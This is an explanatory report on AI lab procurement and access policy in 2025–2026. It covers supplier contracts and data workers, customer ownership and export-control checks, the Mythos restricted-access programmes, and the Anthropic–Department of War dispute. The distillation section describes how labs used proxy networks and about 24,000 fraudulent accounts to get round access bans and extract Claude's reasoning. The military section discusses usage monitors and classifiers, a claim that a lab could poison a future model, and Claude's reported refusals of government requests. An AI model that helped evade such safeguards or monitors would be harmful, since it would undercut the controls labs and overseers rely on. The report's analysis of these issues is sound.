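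The contract should say that the supplier may reuse ordinary know-how, such as how to interview a radiologist, but may not reuse the lab's tasks, scoring guides or test results, even with the lab's name removed. A lab can't expect a supplier to unlearn general skills, but a scoring guide that took the lab months to develop is more than general experience.

Mercor also bought Deeptune, a start-up that recreates business software so that AI agents can practise on it. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Foody had personally invested in Deeptune. This raised a conflict-of-interest question because he stood to gain from the sale. The question mainly concerns Mercor's other shareholders, but it would also matter to a lab if a supplier recommended a subcontractor in which the supplier's executives own shares. The lab's contract should therefore require the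 supplier to disclose such interests.

### Pay, consent and disturbing material

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a worker it calls Victoria, who trained a leading lab's model through one of these platforms. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and workers lost their pay for tasks that ran over. One account can't show how common this is. But someone who will earn nothing after 20 minutes has a good reason to submit a task before fully checking it, so a lab that sets such limits may be damaging its own data.

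Contractors may also have little say in what they contribute to. Mercor has kept contractors from knowing whose AI they are training, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI to Do Human*. This protects the lab's plans, but contractors can't refuse to work for a particular company without knowing its name. The lab could at least let the supplier tell them what kind of company the client is, how it will use their work, and what monitoring software will record.

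Contractors can also lose income when a client stops work. People on Meta's projects could not log hours during the pause, and those on at least one project were told only that its scope was under review. A lab can reduce the harm by agreeing to fund two weeks' pay if it suspends work through no fault of the contractors. For 500 contractors earning $1,000 a week each, that would cost the lab $1 million.

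The best-known case of exposure to disturbing material involved Sama, a company whose workers in Kenya labelled text to help OpenAI build a filter for harmful content. *TIME* reported in January 2023 that the workers had read graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture. They took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts with Sama set an hourly rate of $12.50. OpenAI said it had understood that workers would get individual counselling and could refuse tasks without penalty. It also said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. Workers told *TIME* that the support was inadequate.

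A lab that knows only the hourly rate it pays the supplier can't tell whether the workers are paid fairly. The contract could set a minimum take-home wage, a daily limit on graphic material and a right to switch tasks without losing pay. The lab should check that the supplier follows these terms by talking to workers without their managers present.

Published supplier codes address only part of this. Google's code requires suppliers to pay lawful wages and provide safe conditions, but minimum wage laws often don't cover self-employed contractors. DeepMind went further in 2022, when it worked with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, on guidelines that include paying data workers above the local living wage and testing each task on a small group first. Such a test should show if a task takes longer than the contract allows, for example 30 minutes instead of 20. OpenAI's and Anthropic's current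 contracts with data suppliers are private, so outsiders can't compare their terms on disturbing work.

### What to check before signing

The table applies seven contract terms to these cases. Any claim in it that a term would have helped is a judgement from the public facts, because a lab may already have had that term in its contract.

| Term | Where it would have helped | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
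| List of subcontractors and important software | Mercor: a lab could have asked about the compromised tool as soon as the problem became public | The list changes often, and someone has to read it |
| Access limits | Mercor: the intruder would have found fewer client files | The lab has to build and run a platform for the work |
| Data separation | Scale: fewer people would have known several clients' plans | Duplicate staff and systems |
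| Breach notice | Mercor: labs could have protected affected projects sooner, if they heard late | Low, though early reports may be wrong |
| Right to inspect | Scale: a client could have checked whether Meta had access | An auditor's fees, and care with other clients' files |
| Source warranties | Mercor, if the claim about other companies' material is true | Slower work and a higher price |
| Replacement supplier | Scale and Mercor: clients could have moved work quickly | A second company learns the lab's methods |

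Access limits look like the best value for an expensive or sensitive project. Mercor attributed the limited damage to many customers keeping the work on their own platforms. The lab should keep instructions and discussions on its platform too, because the published samples appeared to include messages and support tickets. A contractor could still photograph the screen, but would get only a few of the tasks.

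Reporting a breach takes little enough effort that labs can require it of every supplier. But with a deadline as short as OpenAI's 24 hours, a supplier may only have time to learn that someone got into its systems. Labs should therefore set a second deadline, perhaps five days later, for a provisional list of the affected projects, even if the supplier has to correct it later.

Reviewing a list of Mercor's software would probably not have prevented the breach, since few reviewers would have objected to such a widely used tool. An inspection might have found files that Mercor no longer needed to keep. A security certificate is not a substitute for inspection, because it may not cover the systems that hold a lab's data. ComplianceHub.Wiki lists a lawsuit over the Mercor breach that also names the compliance firm Delve Technologies as a defendant.

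A source warranty, the supplier's promise that it has the rights to its material, won't reveal a stolen spreadsheet, so contractors should also have to record where each uploaded file came from. The warranty, like an indemnity from Character.AI, is worth little if the company that gave it fails. Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama told creditors in November 2026 that it was winding down, citing lawsuits.

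The risk that a supplier will fail is also a reason to have a replacement ready. But if two suppliers hold the full instructions, thieves could steal them from either one. A lab can limit this risk by giving the second supplier a small project in a different subject and sharing the remaining instructions only if the first supplier fails.

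## Checking who the customer is and restricting strong models, 2025 to 2026

Meta's stake in Scale AI gave labs a reason to check who owned their suppliers. They also have to check who owns their customers. A company with an address in Dublin or Singapore may have a parent company in a country where the lab refuses to sell. A lab that misses this can break the law or help a competitor copy its model.

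Reviewers can make four checks. An identity check establishes that the customer exists and is the one opening the account. A sanctions check compares names with government lists of sanctioned people and companies. An export-control check asks whether the law restricts sending particular goods, software or technical knowledge to this recipient. An ownership check traces who controls the customer, because a sanctioned or restricted company may own a customer that isn't on any list itself.

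Anthropic's commercial terms require customers to obey US sanctions and export law and to comply with the company's list of supported regions. If Anthropic reasonably believes the law prohibits it from serving a customer, it can end the contract immediately, without the 30 days' notice it normally gives.

### Tracing who controls a customer

Anthropic's terms already ruled out use in China, but Chinese companies kept getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any organisation controlled through its ownership from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. That includes any customer "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by companies headquartered in such a region. The Decoder called this the first such change by a major US AI company.

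Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 55% of a German software firm that wants to use Claude. The Shanghai company then has a 33% financial interest in the German firm (0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33). If the German firm paid €1 million in dividends and the holding company passed on its share, the Shanghai company would receive €330,000.

With 60% of the votes, the Shanghai company can normally choose the holding company's directors, who can then use the 55% stake to choose the German firm's directors. The Shanghai company therefore decides who runs the German firm, even though most of the profit goes to other people.

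The published rule supports the second reading, so Anthropic should turn the German firm down. The rule's main test is control, and majority ownership is one example of it. Anthropic's announcement doesn't define "indirectly", so the firm's lawyer could argue for the 33% figure, but would lose if the control test applies on its own.

US sanctions apply through chains of ownership in the same way. In an example from OFAC, the Treasury office that administers them, a blocked person (someone Americans generally can't do business with) owns 50% of one company, which owns 50% of another. OFAC treats both companies as blocked, even though the person's indirect share of the second is only 25%.

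OFAC's threshold is 50% or more, whereas Anthropic's is more than 50%, so a customer with two equal owners could fall under OFAC's rule but not Anthropic's. OFAC also adds blocked owners' stakes together, so three with 20% each would be enough. Anthropic refers to "companies" in the plural, which suggests that it would also add stakes together, but it doesn't say so.

Ownership percentages can also fail to show who controls a company. An investor with 45% of the shares controls it if they also have the right to appoint most of the directors. A reviewer should therefore ask for an ownership chart that goes up to the ultimate parent company, and for any agreement that gives a minority owner extra votes, vetoes or board seats.

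A customer's ownership can change after it signs. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from transferring their contracts without consent, but someone who buys a customer's shares doesn't normally need a transfer, because the same company remains the customer. Requiring customers to report changes of ownership would close that gap.

Anthropic looks at ownership as well as location mainly because a government such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or help its intelligence services, wherever they operate. The rule can still exclude harmless customers. The German firm might make appointment software for dentists, but Anthropic would turn the firm away because it can't know in advance what the parent company will demand.

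### Export rules in the United States and China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the main US export rules. Its Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would automatically extend the restrictions on certain listed companies to foreign companies they own. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the rule applies when listed companies own 50% or more of a foreign company, with their stakes added together. BIS suspended the rule after a trade agreement with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. A lab signing a one-year contract in December 2026 should still check whether the other company has listed owners, because the rule could return within weeks.

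A second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since 19 November 2026. It requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide a significant amount of computing to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

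Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a rating of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Capacity in linked data centres counts together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between them.

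The rule is a considerable change from BIS's earlier advice that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its export regulations, because the seller sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill to give it the power to restrict remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. Opponents could use this history to argue in court that BIS lacks that power, but data centres have to comply in the meantime.

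Chip suppliers must now look at the customers of the data centres they supply. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects suppliers to keep records of a centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in the restricted countries owns or controls a customer. If the centre won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before going ahead.

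A lab that rents chips abroad can therefore expect questions about its own owners. If it rents out spare capacity, it should ask its customers the same questions, since the rule covers indirect access. For example, a Singapore company might rent 1,000 H100s and pass the computing power to a company in Shanghai. Checking only the Singapore company's registration would not reveal this.

BIS also removed the separate export category for model weights, which the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had created. The government never enforced that rule. Sanctions and restrictions on particular recipients still apply when a lab sends weights abroad, but the lab now has to rely more on its own contract and security.

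The ownership tests in these rules differ enough that passing one doesn't mean passing the others.

| Rule | Owners it looks for | Test | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's regional restriction | Companies based in unsupported regions | Control, including ownership above 50% | In force |
| US sanctions | Blocked people and companies | 50% or more, counted together | In force |
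| Affiliates Rule | Companies on certain US lists | 50% or more, counted together | Suspended through 10 January 2027 |
| Remote-access rule | An ultimate parent based in Macau, China or another listed country | Location of headquarters | In force |

China has also proposed controls. AsiaOne reported that a draft of 16 October 2026 covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict putting certain Chinese models on servers overseas, but not their use through a website, app or API. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers.

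For a lab outside China, the draft matters most in research partnerships and in deals to run an unpublished Chinese model. The reviewer should ask the Chinese partner which technologies it will send and who will obtain any approval. ChinaTalk reports that exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, so a partner can't wait for the final list before acting.

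### Distillation through false accounts

Customers own what Claude writes for them, but Anthropic bans them from using it to train competing models or helping someone else do so. A hospital could probably have Claude sort 10,000 letters and then train a small program on the results to sort the rest, because that program wouldn't compete with Claude. A start-up that trained a rival coding assistant on code written by Claude would break the rule.

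Only customers have agreed to this term. If a customer sells a collection of Claude's answers, Anthropic can act against that customer, but it has no contract with the buyer.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese labs of large-scale violations of the ban. The company counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. These came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might make without attracting attention.

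DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. A model trained on such explanations can learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers against scoring guides, work that labs otherwise pay experts to do. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model.

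Anthropic doesn't sell to China, so the Chinese labs bought access through proxy services, which resell it through large networks of accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Some of the traffic went through third-party cloud platforms, where a model's developer depends on its cloud partner to notice misuse.

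Anthropic linked the campaigns to the three labs through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't check this because the logs are private. TechInformed reported that none of the three labs had responded publicly by the time of its article. Anthropic also used the findings to argue for the chip export controls it already supported.

The traffic figures are probably reliable, since Anthropic was counting requests to its own service. Its claim that the Chinese labs' progress depended "in significant part" on American models is harder to establish, because doing so would require those labs' training records.

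Fortune (2026) asked where misuse ends and standard industry practice begins. Labs routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Anthropic trained on books without asking their authors. But Anthropic's complaint is about false accounts and violations of its terms, so it would still apply even if training on another model's outputs were lawful.

Distillation also raises a safety concern. Anthropic thinks distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which seems right unless the copying lab builds its own. The same concern applies when a cloud partner trains on a lab's outputs.

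### What identity checks can and cannot stop

In response, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up offers, the routes that fraudsters used most. It also built classifiers to detect suspicious patterns and shared technical evidence with other labs, cloud companies and authorities.

Identity checks work best against people who open many accounts cheaply, but the added expense won't stop a determined lab. If, for illustration, each convincing false identity cost $50, a network of 20,000 would cost $1 million, little compared with the cost of training a leading model.

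Customer verification checks help more by limiting how many accounts an attacker can use. With only 200 accounts, the three labs would have had to send about 80,000 requests through each one, which a monitoring system could easily spot. Verification and monitoring make each other more effective, which is a good reason to fund both.

Even when a lab has correctly identified an account holder, someone else may be using the account. A person with a valid passport can rent out an account, and a real company can resell its access without permission. The lab can look for signs of this, such as shared payment cards, synchronised requests, or tens of thousands of variations on one prompt from supposedly unrelated accounts.

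Stricter checks also make access harder for honest users. Students and independent security researchers may have no company registration to show, and they use some of the routes that Anthropic has tightened. A lab could start them with a low request limit and raise it as they build a record. Such access would be of little use to distillers, who need a high volume of requests.

### Project Glasswing and vetted users

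Some models are risky enough that a lab wants to choose each customer. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally and instead offered it through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that maintain important software. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely.

Anthropic's named launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations also got access. They could use Mythos for defensive work, such as scanning their own systems and open-source code for flaws, and the launch partners were to share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

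*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to the project in June, after working with the first partners, the security industry and the US government. New members had to meet Anthropic's requirements before joining.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect for Mythos the same month, which made monitoring stricter. The stored requests should help investigators notice if a member's employee switches from scanning the company's own code to probing someone else's.

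Outsiders nevertheless reached Mythos through a contractor's environment in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic said it was investigating. A large bank with excellent security may still give access to a small contractor whose security is weaker. A reviewer who approves a company for a restricted-access model should therefore ask which contractors will have access, give each person a separate account, and require the contractors to keep logs.

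In October, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three access tiers. Security teams apply for the tier that suits their work, and those that qualify get models with fewer blocks on cybersecurity requests. Anthropic moved Glasswing members into the tier called Specialized Access.

A criminal and a tester hired by a bank to break into its systems may send a lab the same request for a working attack on a particular server. Vetting customers gives the lab context that the request lacks, much as OpenAI's production review did in 2020. Asking the tester for proof that the bank agreed to the test is still worthwhile, because a qualified professional can attack a system without permission.

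Anthropic introduced the current division on 9 November 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Access to Mythos matters to vaccine researchers, for example, because a filter may flag their ordinary questions about a virus as dangerous.

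Fable, the public version, and Mythos, the restricted one, share a model, so vetting Mythos applicants carefully protects the public only if Fable's safeguards work. Someone who gets past those safeguards may get much of the same help without applying for access. Anthropic's reviewers therefore have to assess Fable's safeguards as carefully as they assess Mythos applicants.

OpenAI started a comparable scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, or an employer can apply for a team, and approved users then get fewer refusals on security work. They are still not allowed to create malware, steal data or test systems without authorisation. OpenAI has also limited GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, to approved organisations.

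### Who gets the head start

The case for narrow access is that defenders need time to repair flaws before attackers find them. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's May 2026 update on *Project Glasswing*. They could find flaws faster than people could check, report and repair them. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, attackers could have used it to search the same software while thousands of those flaws were still unrepaired.

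The figure is Anthropic's count of flaws found, not attacks prevented. It still supports a delay, because a flaw that only defenders know about is much less dangerous than one that everyone can find.

Narrow access also protects people who never use the model. When Microsoft fixes Windows, a small hospital that installs the update benefits. But the hospital may also depend on an old booking system from a supplier that no Glasswing member scans. The hospital faces the same attackers as JPMorganChase, but has less money, fewer staff and no early access to the model.

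Anthropic decided which banks, countries and security companies got access to Mythos first, and the public had no say. This is the strongest part of the complaint that labs choose who gets protected. Some of the choices also had commercial effects. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, could use Mythos months before competitors outside the programme. Amazon and Google, two other launch partners, have invested in Anthropic.

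These choices are easy to defend on other grounds, since an attack on Amazon's cloud could affect millions of people. Any list short enough to be safe would have left out organisations with a good claim to be included. The US government's involvement in the June expansion gave the selection some outside input, but that might not reassure a hospital in a country with no members.

Giving the hospital a Mythos account might not help much either. If repairs are the bottleneck, the hospital needs someone to fix the booking system more than it needs a longer list of flaws. As a condition of early access, a lab could require well-funded members to scan and repair software that hospitals and water companies share.

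The lab could also publish its criteria, answer applications within a fixed time and let refused applicants request a second review from someone outside the sales team. It would have to keep a few details private, such as the signs of fraud it looks for, but it has less reason to hide how many applicants it refuses or whether its investors and largest customers get access faster than others.

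## The dispute over limits on military use, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic decided which customers to trust with Mythos, a strong model. Its dispute with the US military was about whether a supplier may limit how a customer it has accepted uses a model. The Department of War, as the Defense Department has called itself since September 2025, wanted to use Claude for anything the law allowed, but Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions. The department responded by blacklisting the company, and two federal courts then reached opposite results.

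Much of what outsiders know about the terms comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August. Lin treated most of the facts as undisputed. Many come from statements by Anthropic's own staff, which the government had a chance to contradict but mostly didn't.

### Anthropic's policy for the military

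Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's restrictions applied throughout this period.

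The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene during a conversation. In Claude Gov, a monitor gave each prompt a risk score but couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

The usage policy was also looser. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting AI choose and attack targets without a person deciding.

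Lin found that this policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see how the department used the model. Suppose an analyst loaded the phone-location records of a million Americans and asked Claude Gov who had attended a protest. The request would probably break the policy, but Anthropic would hear of it only if an official, a partner or a journalist found out. Claude might refuse the request, but only because of its training.

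An official who objected to the search could still point to a written term, but Anthropic was defending a limit that it couldn't police.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which would let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude for anything the law allows. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every department contract to buy AI.

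Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March.

Amodei's objection on weapons was that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He had a similar worry about surveillance, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A better model could resolve the reliability objection, but the legal objection is about what the law should be, and an AI company has less special authority on that question.

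Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had wanted a role in operations. By his account, its leaders told him on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond the usage policy. But if Michael's account is right, the offer was a poor one, because a commander with ten minutes to act can plan around a fixed limit much more easily than around an executive who might not answer the phone.

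Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth also raised the Defense Production Act, which he said might let the department compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as essential.

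Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on a contract. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) repeats a CNBC report that the military kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war.

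### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, gives the main wording and three "red lines". The two on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons are close to Anthropic's, and the third rules out high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. So the companies disagreed mainly about which terms would prevent such uses.

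The contract lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes" and then adds limits, most of which refer back to law or policy. The system may not independently direct an autonomous weapon where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control", so the restriction doesn't apply where none of them requires it. Directive 3000.09, the department's main policy on autonomous weapons, sets conditions for them but doesn't ban them. Anthropic's limit applied regardless of department policy.

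A government can also change its policies. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so loosening them later would make no difference. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives a date for Directive 3000.09, but in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, and the surveillance passage names several laws without specifying their current versions. Unless the unpublished parts of the contract address this, a government lawyer could argue that "applicable law" means whatever law is in force at the time.

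The first version of the surveillance term barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for monitoring under some constraint. It also didn't mention data the government buys. US agencies have bought location records from commercial brokers without a warrant, so the analyst with a million phone records might have had a lawful purpose under that version.

On 2 March OpenAI and the department added two sentences to the contract, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including deliberate tracking with personal data bought commercially. This improves on the February text because the analyst's search would now clearly break the contract.

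The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave a gap. If an analyst maps a foreign official's contacts and finds 5,000 Americans among them, nobody set out to monitor those Americans. US surveillance law similarly distinguishes targeting someone from picking up their messages by accident, so the wording may just be ordinary drafting. But it makes a breach harder to prove, because OpenAI would have to show intent.

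OpenAI adds that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, won't use its services without a new agreement. That assurance appears in OpenAI's summary but not in the contract language it quotes.

OpenAI relies more on its technical controls. Its models run only in the cloud, never on a device such as a drone's own computer, and OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. This argument is persuasive for a drone that has to keep working when its radio link fails, but less so for software in a data centre that picks targets and sends the coordinates to weapons elsewhere. For such software, OpenAI depends on the contract and on its safety stack, the technical safeguards around the model.

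OpenAI keeps full discretion over the safety stack and can run and update classifiers to check that nobody crosses the red lines. This is the biggest difference from Claude Gov. But like any classifiers, these have trouble with context. A list of coordinates looks much the same whether it is for a relief convoy or an air strike. OpenAI also doesn't explain how much classified traffic its staff may read, or what happens if a classifier blocks something a commander insists is lawful.

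OpenAI staff with security clearances will be "in the loop", which could mean that they approve sensitive uses or only give advice. OpenAI does not mention any power to stop an operation. The department had just blacklisted a competitor over what Hegseth called a "veto", so it seems unlikely to have given OpenAI one.

The published contract language has no termination clause. OpenAI says on its question-and-answer page that it could end the contract if the government broke it, "as with any contract". Standard federal contracts often require a supplier to keep working during a dispute, so termination may be slower than OpenAI's answer suggests. After February, any lab would also have to consider what else the government might do to a supplier that ended a contract.

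Amodei told his staff that the safety layer was "safety theater", according to a leaked internal memo quoted in Lin's order. He had just lost the customer to a rival, so he was not a neutral judge. OpenAI replies to such criticism that no single layer has to provide all the protection. It also says other labs had reduced their technical guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies, which is a fairly accurate description of Claude Gov.

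| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI, with the March additions |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with bought data |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Where the model runs | On partners' and government systems | In the cloud only |
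| What the lab can see | Nothing directly | Whatever its classifiers and cleared staff can see, to an unknown extent |
| What can block a request | The model's trained refusals | Trained refusals and OpenAI's other safeguards |

Anthropic's wording is stronger on weapons, but OpenAI is much better able to notice a breach. The comparison is closer on surveillance. Anthropic's ban applies regardless of intent but covers only "mass" surveillance, while OpenAI's could protect a single person.

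Much less is public about Google's and xAI's terms. Google promised after Project Maven not to build weapons, but it removed that pledge from its AI Principles in February 2025. Hegseth's January order covers every AI contract, so any new deal with either company should contain the "any lawful use" term. He also told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. Google and xAI may still have extra limits like the ones OpenAI obtained.

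### Who should set the limits

The case for letting the government set the limits is that it is accountable to voters, who can remove a president but not Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The argument gets stronger with more suppliers, because if four labs each had their own rules, a commander would have to remember which model could be used for which task. Someone who likes Anthropic's limits might still object if another supplier refused to help defend an ally.

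Accountability works less well in secret, since voters can't punish a surveillance programme they don't know about. The argument also supports changing suppliers more than punishing one. Thayer himself accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows what its product can't do. An engine maker can state a maximum temperature without usurping the air force's authority. For illustration, if a model misidentified one vehicle in 1,000 and a weapons system used it to check 20,000, it would make about 20 mistakes, some of which might kill people. The department also tests models, so Anthropic isn't alone in knowing their limits. A limit based on reliability should therefore specify the test result that would lift it, such as an error rate that both sides accept. The argument gives little support to the surveillance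 limit, because a model that tracked Americans with perfect reliability would be more worrying than an unreliable one.

OpenAI's layered approach responds to the weakness in Anthropic's position, which is that a promise nobody can check may not change what anyone does. But classifiers that can detect and block forbidden uses give the lab more power over the military than Anthropic had. The better they work, the more they resemble the veto that Hegseth objected to. OpenAI avoided this problem in February mostly because the department agreed to its controls, and that agreement may end the first time the controls block something urgent.

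Limits in statute would avoid some of these difficulties. They would bind the department whichever model it bought, so a lab wouldn't lose the work to a more permissive one for insisting on them. Courts, inspectors and Congress could enforce them. Anthropic's complaint that surveillance law is out of date is an argument for legislation, since a contract with one supplier can't fix the law. But Congress may take years to act, and until it does, an "all lawful uses" clause allows uses that the old laws don't prohibit because their drafters didn't foresee them.

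The surveillance limit seems better suited to statute, because it concerns what Americans should have to accept from their government. The weapons limit depends more on what a particular model can currently do, which a contract can reflect more closely than a law can.

### The California ruling

The department designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. Lin's case concerned the narrower law, section 3252 of the US military code. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August.

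The government's reasons were essentially those in a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it couldn't do either, because Claude Gov doesn't change once it is running on the department's systems, and Anthropic can't access it there. To alter the model, Anthropic would have to train a new one, which the department would test before using.

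The government offered nothing to rebut this. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that the department could no longer trust Anthropic. Michael's memo blamed the lost trust largely on the company's statements to the press, so Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech.

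She also found that the designation didn't fit the statute, because Congress had covert sabotage in mind and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She further found that the government hadn't given the company the notice or chance to respond that the Fifth Amendment required.

The department also skipped its own checks. Hegseth was supposed to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his letters. Under the department's rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk. Michael did it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. A lab would have a similar conflict of interest if its lead salesperson wrote the safety review.

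The government admitted that Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic had no basis in law, but the ban had already caused alarm. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company about the measures, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Lin's ruling protects a lab from punishment for arguing in public, but it doesn't give the lab a right to set limits on the military. Lin didn't require the department to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms, and the department could choose another supplier at any time.

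### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges under that law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

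The two laws use similar words, but the differences decided the case.

| | Section 3252 | The 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| The catch-all verb | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Is a bad motive needed? | Yes, Lin found | No, the D.C. Circuit held |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. According to The National Law Review, the majority counted Anthropic's training Claude not to do certain things as manipulating the product's design and operation. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also had "no quarrel" with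 Lin's conclusions under the other law.

This can be reconciled with Lin's finding that the usage policy was purely contractual, because the majority relied on Claude's training as well as the policy. By the time the court ruled, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judges thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply a changed version later. They also cited times when Claude had refused government requests, though Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

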